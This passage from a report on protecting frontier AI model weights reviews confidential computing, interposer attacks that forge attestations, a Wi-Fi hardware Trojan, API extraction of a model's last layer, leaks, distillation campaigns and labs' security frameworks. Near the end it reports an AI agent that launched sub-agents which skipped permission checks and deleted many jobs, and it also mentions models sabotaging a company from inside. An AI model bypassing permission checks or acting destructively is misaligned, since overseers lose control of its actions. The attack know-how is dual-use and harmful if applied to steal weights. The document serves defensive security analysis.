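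Attestation proves that the approved code is running, but not that the code is safe. If the approved program has a flaw that lets an attacker read its memory, the proof will still look valid.

The protection is also weaker inside the GPU than on the way to it. According to *CloakLM* by Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), NVIDIA's system controls which software may read the GPU's memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, because decrypting them at every step would be too slow. Someone who tapped the memory chips directly could therefore read the weights. NVIDIA doesn't claim to prevent this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the system, lists sophisticated physical attacks on that memory as outside the system's threat model.

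### Who still has to be trusted

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that secure enclaves let different parties run a chip, secure it and control the data. A developer that rents machines no longer has to trust the cloud company's administrators not to access the weights. It still has to trust the chipmaker, because everything depends on the chipmaker's signature and, as Gekker and colleagues note, the chipmaker usually manages the keys by default. It also has to trust its own engineers who approve the code and whoever guards the building.

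Outsiders can't easily check whether the chipmaker deserves this trust. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* calls NVIDIA's system a major step forward, but reports that it encrypts the contents of some internal messages without encrypting their metadata, and that its proprietary parts hinder further analysis. Gekker and colleagues add that even the best deployments rely on dozens of components, any one of which can expose the weights if compromised.

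Jain and colleagues say that most models run without the technology, and cite earlier measurements of a roughly 10–20% slowdown. The protection also ends at the edge of the connected GPU system, so it doesn't cover traffic between racks, and a single machine without the feature leaves a gap in the protection.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, academics showed that someone with access to a server can defeat this protection cheaply by using an interposer, a small device that sits between the server and its memory modules. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium helped develop one such attack, called Battering RAM. The university says the device cost less than 50 euros and needed only limited access to the motherboard. It extracted sensitive data despite the software fixes Intel and AMD had made after the team's previous attack.

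A second group, at Georgia Tech and Purdue, built its device from secondhand equipment for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). The group's attack works on servers with DDR5, the newer type of memory, whereas Intel says Battering RAM was specific to an older generation. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which a dishonest operator already has.

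Besides exposing the contents of one machine, TEE.fail let Chuang and colleagues extract the key behind an Intel processor's attestations, even though the machine's official status was fully trusted and up to date. With that key they could forge attestations for computers that had no protection. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran a language-model application without protection while it passed the attestation check.

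The researchers didn't steal a model's weights, but a developer that sends its decryption key to any machine with a valid-looking proof might send it to one that a thief controls. The thief wouldn't have to get into the developer's data centre, because a key taken from a similar server elsewhere might be enough to produce such a proof.

Both attacks exploit the same weakness. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same result if the key hasn't changed, so someone watching the memory can recognise repeated values. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers avoided this but could protect only 512 megabytes, whereas the newer design can protect up to a terabyte. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't correct the problem on existing processors with an update, so a real fix requires new hardware.

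Intel and AMD haven't promised a fix for the TEE.fail attack. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research doesn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD says the same in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and adds that it plans no mitigations.

This answer is defensible for a well-guarded data centre, where a stranger would struggle to open a server and attach anything to it, but poor for a developer that wants to install its model on a customer's premises. Gekker and colleagues present such installations as one of the attractions of confidential computing, because the developer could use hardware it doesn't own and still control the weights. But the people with physical access to that hardware may be the ones the developer doesn't trust. The same risk exists at a data centre in a country whose government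 could order the operator to let government technicians in.

Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain services that had relied on attestation from strangers' computers have started checking a machine's location or accepting only listed processors. A developer could do this more easily, since it should know which machines it rents. A forged attestation would then help a thief only if the stolen key came from a listed processor.

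### Scrambling the layout of GPU memory

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues presented in June 2026, assumes that the weights can be read from GPU memory and tries to make a stolen copy of that memory hard to use. Its threat model is almost the reverse of the one for confidential computing. It treats the server's operating system as trusted and the surroundings as untrusted, including other customers' machines, other GPUs on the same internal network, and devices attached to the cable between processor and GPU. An attacker in any of these positions can see the raw data but not the records that show where each part of the model is.

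An attacker normally doesn't need those records, because the usual software places a model's layers in order in long, continuous stretches of memory, and the attacker can work out the structure from the data itself. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters them in 2-megabyte pieces across the GPU's memory. It can also fill the GPU's connection to the processor with dummy traffic, which slows down anyone trying to copy data over it.

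Jain and colleagues tested it against two published attacks, on models of 8 to 30 billion parameters for most of the measurements.

| Test | Without CloakLM | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Share of memory in continuous stretches, Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 2% |
| Rebuilding a model from a memory copy within about eight hours | Up to 11 gigabytes | Not feasible even at 64 megabytes |
| Accuracy of a small two-way classifier rebuilt from intercepted traffic | About 90% | About 50%, the same as guessing |
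| Time to copy 48 gigabytes from the GPU | About 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes |

CloakLM did not measurably slow the models' answers as long as it reshuffled the memory no more than about once every 1,500 processing steps. Each shuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. The dummy traffic added 9 seconds to loading time for the smallest model and 36 seconds for the largest.

How well these methods protect the weights is harder to judge. For the traffic test, Jain and colleagues simulated the interception in software rather than with a real device. In the memory test, the attacker tried different orders of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. A 64-megabyte model has 32 pieces, which can be ordered in 32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways, too many to try. But each piece still contains readable weights, and a better attacker might match pieces by patterns in the numbers, much as Brown and colleagues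 realigned weights that kept changing.

Jain and colleagues want rebuilding a model to cost as much as training it, but an eight-hour test can't show that their scheme achieves this. They say they aim to raise the thief's costs, not to guarantee secrecy, and acknowledge that someone who takes over the server's operating system can defeat the scheme. It therefore doesn't protect against the kind of thief in most of the egress experiments.

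### A Trojan in the chip

Attestation does not help if the chip itself is compromised. A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit added to a chip during design or manufacture. Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, tested one meant for small wireless devices that run their own AI models. The attacker is the chip's designer or manufacturer, or someone who pays them. The circuit reads the weights from the chip's memory and hides one byte of them in each ordinary Wi-Fi transmission, which a receiver within range can pick up.

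The circuit needed about 1% more logic than the clean version of the radio component. It leaked roughly 3,105 bytes per second without disturbing the normal connection. The largest model tested, a 22-megabyte image classifier, took just under two hours to leak. With a weak signal, the receiver would need nine copies to correct the errors, which would take about 18 hours. The test board was too small to hold an AI processor as well, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside.

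This attack would work poorly against frontier models. At the same rate, a 2-terabyte file would take about 20 years to leak. Data-centre GPUs don't need a Wi-Fi transmitter, and they keep most of a large model in separate memory chips. A Trojan in one of these GPUs would have to send the weights through the data centre's network, where an egress limit could slow the leak.

The concern about suppliers, however, also applies here. Barbaza and colleagues explain that most methods for finding such a circuit need the chip's design files or a clean chip for comparison, which a buyer usually lacks. Taking the chip apart destroys it and may still miss a circuit this small. A fingerprint of the software wouldn't reveal the circuit either.

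### Hardware that keeps the weights in custody

Gekker and colleagues propose a more radical solution, the secure weight module, which is one sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computing with them. Banks and other companies already keep cryptographic keys in comparable devices, which use a key on request but never release it. A weight module would similarly take in a prompt and return an answer without releasing the weights.

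The device would have no operating system, drivers or other general-purpose software for a hacker to exploit. Fixed circuits would keep the memory holding the weights apart from the memory for prompts and answers, and a separate monitor would raise an alarm at any unexpected operation. If someone tried to open the device, it would detect the attempt and erase its secrets. Because it would be simpler than an ordinary GPU, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of the design are secure.

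Nobody has built such a module yet. Existing key-storage devices contain fairly simple chips, but this module would need a chip as powerful as a full GPU, restricted to running finished models. The current US standard for tamper resistance, FIPS 140-3, wasn't written with attacks by leading states in mind. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that developing protection against such attacks would take 18 months to four years, and they think the complete module is probably several years from production. Their target is a performance loss of less than 10%.

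Kimi K3 is 1.4 terabytes, too large to fit on one current GPU, so a model of that size would probably need many modules with secure links between them. The module also couldn't train models, so the developer would still have to protect the copy on its training machines.

### What ordinary queries revealed in 2024

A sealed module would still have to respond to queries, and its responses can reveal information about the weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer from each of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, using ordinary queries that cost $4 and $12 respectively.

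The attack targeted the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token it might produce next:

scores = **W** × internal state

**W** is the table of weights in that layer. The internal state may contain a few thousand numbers, while the list of scores computed from it has tens of thousands. Because all the scores depend on this smaller set of numbers, an attacker with enough lists can calculate the size of the set, which is the model's width. The attacker can also use the lists to recover **W**, except for an unknown transformation that mixes its columns.

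Carlini and colleagues also found the exact widths of two versions of GPT-3.5, for about $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed the widths. They estimated that extracting the last layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't do so, to keep the weights secure. Companies often keep the width secret because it is a clue to a model's total size.

The attack recovered only the model's last layer, which holds a small share of the weights. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, which Carlini and colleagues used for testing, that layer has 4,096 × 32,000 ≈ 131 million weights, about 1.9% of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version, it's about 0.4%. The other layers lie behind non-linear steps, which break the simple relationship that the attack depends on, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to them. They also saw no immediate practical consequences from the theft of the last layer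 alone.

The attack relied on one interface feature that showed customers the probabilities of likely tokens and another that let them make chosen tokens more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Forbidding customers to use both features in the same query, for instance, raises the cost about tenfold. Adding noise to the token scores also works, though it can make the model less useful.

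These fixes address a known attack but don't set a general limit on what a model's answers can reveal. Gekker and colleagues still listed such a limit as a research need in 2026, noting that AI models have nothing equivalent to the decades of theory behind devices for cryptographic keys. Even a proven limit on leaked weights wouldn't prevent distillation.

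## Recorded leaks, thefts and copying of models

Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper's Reuters story about a congressman's letters of 30 September 2026, reports that few cases of stolen weights are known but names none. The public record does contain two leaks by people who probably had permission to hold the weights, an insider who took other secrets, several intrusions, and many accusations of copying through ordinary queries.

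### Two leaks

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted the weights as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People download torrents from each other's computers, so there was no central copy to delete. The leaker was presumably an approved researcher or someone a researcher had shared the files with.

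Meta asked sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to take down copies of the leaked LLaMA weights, but the torrent kept circulating. Within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest model on laptops. In July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2, so it evidently didn't see the leak as a reason to restrict access to its weights more tightly.

In the second case, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face in late January 2024. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's best model. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as a compressed copy of an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2. The copy carried a watermark, which may be how Mistral knew where it came from. Mensch didn't demand its removal, and suggested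 that the uploader might credit the company.

Neither leaker seems to have needed to break into anything, because both companies had given copies to outsiders and relied on them to keep the files private. The leaks did little visible damage, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if someone leaked a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself.

### The Google engineer

The best-documented insider case is Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. He took designs for the machines that train models, not the models themselves. According to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026), the documents covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems and the software that lets thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

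Ding uploaded the material to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, and at trial they presented over 2,000 pages. While he was uploading files, a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, offered him the job of chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* adds that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google identity card to make it seem that he was at the office.

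According to the 2024 indictment, Google detected an upload that Ding made from China in December 2023, and he told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work. Google searched his network history only after it learned later that month that he had presented himself to investors as Zhisuan's chief executive. The search uncovered his earlier uploads, about 19 months after the first one.

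A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) describes, the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him on the remaining counts to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement.

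Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the US government has imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him.

Prosecutors had evidence that Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme, but they couldn't prove the link to Beijing that the espionage charge required. Espionage convictions will therefore understate how often governments stand to gain from thefts. The case is weaker evidence about the theft of weights, because 2,000 pages are tiny compared with a terabyte file of weights and an egress limit wouldn't have stopped them. The insider controls in the security standards, such as close monitoring of people with access, are a better defence against someone like Ding.

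### Intrusions that stopped short of the weights

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from staff discussions about the company's technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but didn't tell the public or the FBI, because no customer data had been stolen and it believed the hacker was a private individual. The public learned of the intrusion from the New York Times in July 2024. Bengio and colleagues also mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Messages and emails don't contain weights, but a thief can learn from them who has access to the weights and how the company stores them.

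In 2026, Anthropic restricted its frontier model Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, including Apple, Amazon and Cisco, because of its hacking ability. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relays a Bloomberg report, members of a private group on the chat service Discord gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and had credentials. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* reports that the group also guessed the model's online address, using details from a data breach at the recruitment start-up Mercor and what it knew about how Anthropic had set up other models.

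The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the access went beyond that environment. Anthropic's statement does not confirm Bloomberg's account, which relies on documents and one unnamed person.

A congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Latta correctly describes the incident as "not model-weight theft". If the account is accurate, the group could use the model but did not have its weights, and Anthropic could end that access by closing the route the group used. But someone who wanted to steal the weights could also sensibly start with a contractor's login and a supplier's leaked data. A hobby group seems to have gained access this way to a model that its developer considered too dangerous to release.

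### How distillation works

Much of what politicians and newspapers call "model theft" involves no stolen weights. For example, the proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act is about distillation, according to *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* (The Straits Times).

The developer who wants to copy a model, called the teacher, sends it a large number of prompts and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers. At each position in a saved answer, the student calculates a probability for the token that the teacher wrote, and training reduces

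loss = average of −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token).

If the student gave that token a 10% chance, the loss at that position is 2.3, and at 90% it is about 0.1. After enough examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, even on prompts that are new to both. The method works better if the answers include the teacher's reasoning, because the student can then learn how to reach a conclusion as well as the conclusion itself.

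Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, which breaks the terms of use that customers accept.

### The accusations of 2026

In a memo to the House committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. It said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had accessed the models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. Eleven days later, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, concentrating on reasoning, tool use and programming. When Anthropic released a new model during one of these campaigns, the lab behind the campaign redirected about half its traffic to that model within a day.

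Sixteen million exchanges is a small amount of data for training a language model. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, they come to 16 billion tokens. Alibaba's small Qwen2-1.5B, one of the models in the compression experiments, was trained on roughly 7 trillion, over 400 times as many. The accused labs must therefore have done most of their training on other material. Copied answers may still account for much of a model's skill, because a developer can use them late in training, when a small amount of good data has a large effect.

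Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) summarises more evidence that Anthropic offered in September. One prompt told Claude that it was in a debugging session and should repeat its earlier reasoning word for word, which an ordinary customer has little reason to request. Other accounts sent Claude prompts from a rival's own users, apparently to compare its answers with those of other models. Anthropic banned accounts, blocked some organisations' internet addresses and made its models show a summary of their reasoning instead of the original.

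This is decent evidence that somebody was harvesting answers. Outsiders have a harder time checking who it was, because the accusing company holds the account records and network data that would identify a lab. They also can't easily check how much the copied answers improved any particular Chinese model.

China rejects the accusations. In 2025 an embassy spokesman called similar claims by the House committee about DeepSeek "groundless", according to The Washington Times (2025). In September 2026 the Chinese government again denied the charge and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to contain Chinese developers. Critics point out that American labs trained on pirated books and scraped articles. Copying also goes in the other direction, at least on a small scale. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used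 models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data.

Bans are least effective against the trade in logs of other people's conversations with a model. Some services that run on Western models keep such logs, and a developer can buy them. The logs record normal questions from real customers, so the company that runs the model sees nothing suspicious. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have started sharing information to detect distillation, but this may never detect the use of purchased logs. Grey-market resellers of access, known as "transfer stations", also help buyers get around geographic restrictions.

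Observers disagree about how much Chinese labs owe to distillation. In *AI #191*, the blogger thezvi quotes Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI. Ball would once have guessed that distillation explained about 30% of why Chinese models are so close behind American ones, but he raised that to about 50% after seeing the company's internal evidence. He acknowledges his obvious interest, and nobody outside OpenAI can examine that evidence. In a November joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise attributes much of China's apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models, and adds that American firms help supply the training data.

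If these estimates are roughly right, they weaken the argument that stolen weights lose their value within months. Open models catch up quickly partly because their developers can learn from closed ones, so better defences against distillation would lengthen the lag and make theft more attractive. A possible sign of a longer lag came in autumn 2026, when no major Chinese open-weight model appeared between 21 September and 16 October. One theory was that American defences had improved. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert instead pointed to limits on computing power, among other things, and four weeks is too short a gap to tell.

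### Why a thief might prefer one or the other

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), citing RAND, notes that stolen weights can give a thief the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost. The thief gets every ability the model has, including those nobody thought to ask about, and can remove its refusals. A thief can also steal models that the developer has never released, which distillation can't copy. Distillation transfers only what the teacher model shows in its answers, so the student model may do well on the topics it copied and poorly elsewhere.

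Distillation has some advantages over stealing weights for a company that can already train large models. The company can choose a size for the student model that suits its chips, and its engineers understand how the model works because they designed it. They can copy from several teacher models and start on a new one the day it comes out, whereas stolen weights don't get updated. The legal risk is also smaller, because using a service against its terms is much easier to deny or defend than breaking into a data centre.

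A thief could also use stolen weights for distillation, running the model privately and training its own model on the answers. It could collect as many answers as its chips allow, with the full reasoning and the probability of every token, and no company could ban its account. For a state that already has strong developers, this may be the best use of a stolen model.

### What the lack of reported thefts can show

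The table lists how the public found out about each of the cases above that didn't involve distillation.

| Case | What got out | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | The leaker posted them |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights, compressed | The uploader posted them, then Mistral confirmed it |
| Ding, 2022–2023 | Chip and software designs | An indictment, 22 months after the first upload |
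| OpenAI's messages, 2023 | Details of its technology | A press report, over a year later |
| Microsoft's email systems, 2023–2024 | Staff emails | Microsoft disclosed it in January 2024 |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Access without the weights | A press report |

Only Microsoft disclosed its leak before anyone else did. Other companies have volunteered different kinds of bad news. According to The Next Web, the companies involved disclosed every 2026 incident in which their AI agents broke into outside systems, and regulators caught none of them. Companies have also been open about distillation, but that publicity helps them because they want the government to act against the competitors doing it. Disclosing the loss of its weights would mostly draw attention to a company's own failure.

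A theft becomes public only if the victim notices and the news then gets out. If *d* is the chance of the first, *r* the chance of the second once the victim has noticed, and *n* the number of thefts, then, assuming the thefts are independent,

chance that none becomes public = (1 − d × r)ⁿ.

Suppose that victims notice half of all thefts and that 30% of those become public. Each theft then has a 15% chance of becoming public. The chance of hearing nothing would be 85% after one theft, 61% after three and 4% after 20. Someone who initially saw a 30% chance of a single theft and a 70% chance of none should lower the 30% to about 27% after hearing nothing. These inputs are guesses, but for most plausible values, the lack of public reports is decent evidence against frequent theft and almost no evidence against one or two thefts.

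Whether a theft becomes known also depends on the thief. An activist who posts weights online reveals the theft immediately, so the small number of known leaks probably means there have been few. A criminal who tries to sell the weights or extort the developer has to tell somebody. An intelligence service has good reason to keep the theft secret and can run the model on its own machines for years. Thefts by intelligence services, the attackers that worry RAND most, are therefore the least likely to appear in the public record.

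Distillation makes the theft of weights harder to recognise. If a foreign model suddenly starts to reason like an American one, distillation is usually a more likely explanation than theft. If the foreign lab published its weights, developers could compare them with their own, and a close match would indicate a lightly altered copy rather than a distilled model. They can't do this with a model that a government runs in secret.

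Members of Congress have started asking AI companies about model theft. According to the Office of Sen. Banks (2026), nine companies received letters in April 2026 asking how they detect Chinese espionage, whether they could prevent the theft of their models, and whether they have policies to notify the government of security threats. In letters of 30 September, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to gain illegal access to their weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that a single theft of weights by China could wipe out America's lead in AI.

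Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy immediately responded to Reuters' requests for comment. Full answers to Khanna would be more useful than anything now public, because they would include failed attempts and so give researchers a first idea of how often thieves try. They would also reveal any theft that a company had noticed but not disclosed, though not thefts it had failed to detect.

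## What developers disclose and what outside reviewers report

Until the companies answer questions like Khanna's, most of what the public knows about how they protect frontier weights comes from what they choose to publish. Several have a safety framework, a voluntary document that lists dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the protection the model should get once it has them. Anthropic published one of the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

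### How a framework ties security to danger

Anthropic built its policy on "if-then" commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that if a model passed a certain capability level, such as being able to help make dangerous weapons, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into its own AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are a different scale from RAND's security levels (SLs), although the numbers look alike.

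The May 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set the same conditions for storing a model as for releasing it. Storage matters because a thief can take a model that was never released. Anthropic could store or release a model under ASL-2 safeguards if it was well short of the danger thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, the company first had to put ASL-3 safeguards in place and check that the model didn't need stronger ones.

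Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
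| Stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | ASL-3 protections, extended to more uses | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Ambitious security research projects, central records of all critical development work | Security roughly in line with SL4, and strict limits on even the most privileged insiders |

Anthropic thinks the industry needs SL4 but says it can't commit to it alone. It argues that if careful developers paused to improve their protections while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. As an argument about theft, this works when several companies hold equally capable models, because a thief can steal from the one with the weakest security. The argument is weak when one company is ahead, since nobody else has anything as good to steal. The policy partly allows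 for this. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model capable of automating AI research, it promises to delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The research threshold may also come late for security purposes. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In July 2026 it clarified that the second test requires actual acceleration, so the test wouldn't be met if AI tools only kept progress steady while other sources of progress disappeared. But a model that did so much of a company's research would already be extremely valuable to a rival state.

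### What other developers promised

Some other companies' frameworks specify what kind of attacker their security should stop, and others do not. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 used RAND's scale, recommending roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that can fully automate it. For biological weapons, SL2 is a lower standard than Anthropic's ASL-3, because it is meant to stop a lone professional hacker rather than organised criminals.

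OpenAI's April 2025 framework required a "High" standard of security once a model could, for instance, help novices make known biological weapons. If a model reached a further threshold, called "Critical", the company was to halt development until it had specified stronger controls. The framework described the High standard by types of control and didn't tie it to one of RAND's attacker grades. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

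In its February 2025 framework, Meta restricted access to high-risk models to a core research team and called for protection against hacking. For the most dangerous models, it promised this protection only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which is a large exception. In August 2025, xAI said its security was good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. This claim is bolder than the others because it describes current security and one such theft would disprove it.

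These are the 2025 terms, and a company can rewrite a voluntary framework at any time. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026.

### The ASL-3 standard of May 2025

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had passed the weapons threshold, though it hadn't established that it had. The company said it had more than 100 security controls in place, including limits on outbound data, two-person authorisation for access to the weights, and a ban on software not on an approved list.

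The standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy text quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* lists the attackers it covers: hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It leaves out states that develop new attacks for a particular target.

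On 14 May, eight days before the activation, Anthropic also narrowed what it promised about employees. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. The policy defined these as people who have access to systems that process the weights, or who can request it. ASL-3 therefore covers theft by employees who can't get that access, such as sales staff, but not by engineers who work with the weights every day.

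Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. The first is that the biological danger it had in mind requires many people to have an unguarded model, and a widely shared way around the safeguards is more likely to cause that than a theft. The second is that few employees could steal the weights, so they add little to the risk. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a thief who posts the weights online gives everyone an unguarded model at once. The second assumes that a small number of people means a small risk, but RAND's experts gave syndicates and spies a better than 60% chance of successfully bribing or persuading staff at an ordinary technology company. For AI research abilities, Anthropic argues that the main danger is a model sabotaging the company from inside, which better protection against theft wouldn't prevent.

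The exclusion also makes ASL-3 less demanding than SL3 in one respect, because RAND's third grade of attacker includes an insider who already has access. Anthropic could therefore fully meet its own standard without meeting RAND's.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company falls short of its own security commitments. Those commitments cover attacks by corporate espionage teams, which would include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three rent computing power to Anthropic, so their staff may start with access that an ordinary industrial spy would need months to get. Anthropic can answer that a cloud company's privileged staff count as sophisticated insiders, whom the commitments exclude. The wording allows either reading, but the second leaves out the industrial spies who are best placed to succeed.

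### What Anthropic conceded in August 2026

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required regular risk reports that describe the protections in place and how well they work. The second report, published on 14 August 2026, covers events up to 15 July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the 186-page document, the appendix on weight security says that ASL-3 protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states with chains of new zero-days. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the standard of security needed to stop those attackers.

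Anthropic's admission of its own weakness is strong evidence, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness that customers and thieves will read about. Its claim about its rivals is weaker evidence, because Anthropic can't inspect their systems and benefits from the comparison.

The report also gives three reasons to expect the problem to get worse. Anthropic keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. Models improve faster than defences do. The company's precautions also make theft more attractive, because stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation close off easier ways to access a model's abilities.

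Ten controls appear by name in the appendix:

- egress limits
- approval by two people for access to the weights
- a list of approved software
- hardware security keys for logging in
- authorisation of individual devices
- restrictions on where in the cloud staff can store data
- hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts
- separation of networks
- central monitoring for unusual activity
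- rejection of privileged operations from unapproved locations

Most of these controls also appear in RAND's or the SL5 Task Force's standards, so Anthropic seems to be building the right kinds of defence. How well they work is harder to judge, because Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls and didn't say which six. The two most important controls against bulk theft are the egress limits and the two-person approval. If the six caveats were spread at random, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of those two controls had a weakness that outsiders can't read about.

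In one of the two incidents in the report, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform in April 2026 and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed off the route the same day. Anthropic says that nobody accessed the weights. The delay before the response is more relevant to theft than the speed of the response, because two weeks is enough time to copy a 2-terabyte file more than 70 times at one gigabit per second.

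In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. Anthropic thinks the agent made an honest mistake but can't confirm it because it didn't log that employee's AI use. An agent that copied files instead might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee on such clusters.

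The same report disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that Anthropic doesn't intend to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that weight security was still at ASL-3. The case for stronger protection is better for Model 2 than for the models on sale, because rivals can't distil a model they can't use.

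### Plans for something stronger

Anthropic also publishes a security roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than firm commitments. In May 2026 it postponed a study of highly isolated research systems to work on more ordinary improvements, and doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototypes, though without matching physical security, and run real workloads in them to see how much they reduced productivity. Anthropic now plans to run some finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". It hasn't published the measured reduction, which would be the first real figure for how much isolation slows a lab down.

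A second project checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. The prototype runs on live traffic and resembles the recomputation checks that Rinberg and colleagues tested on small models. An accompanying system that signs internal traffic has so far detected one rare, harmless glitch.

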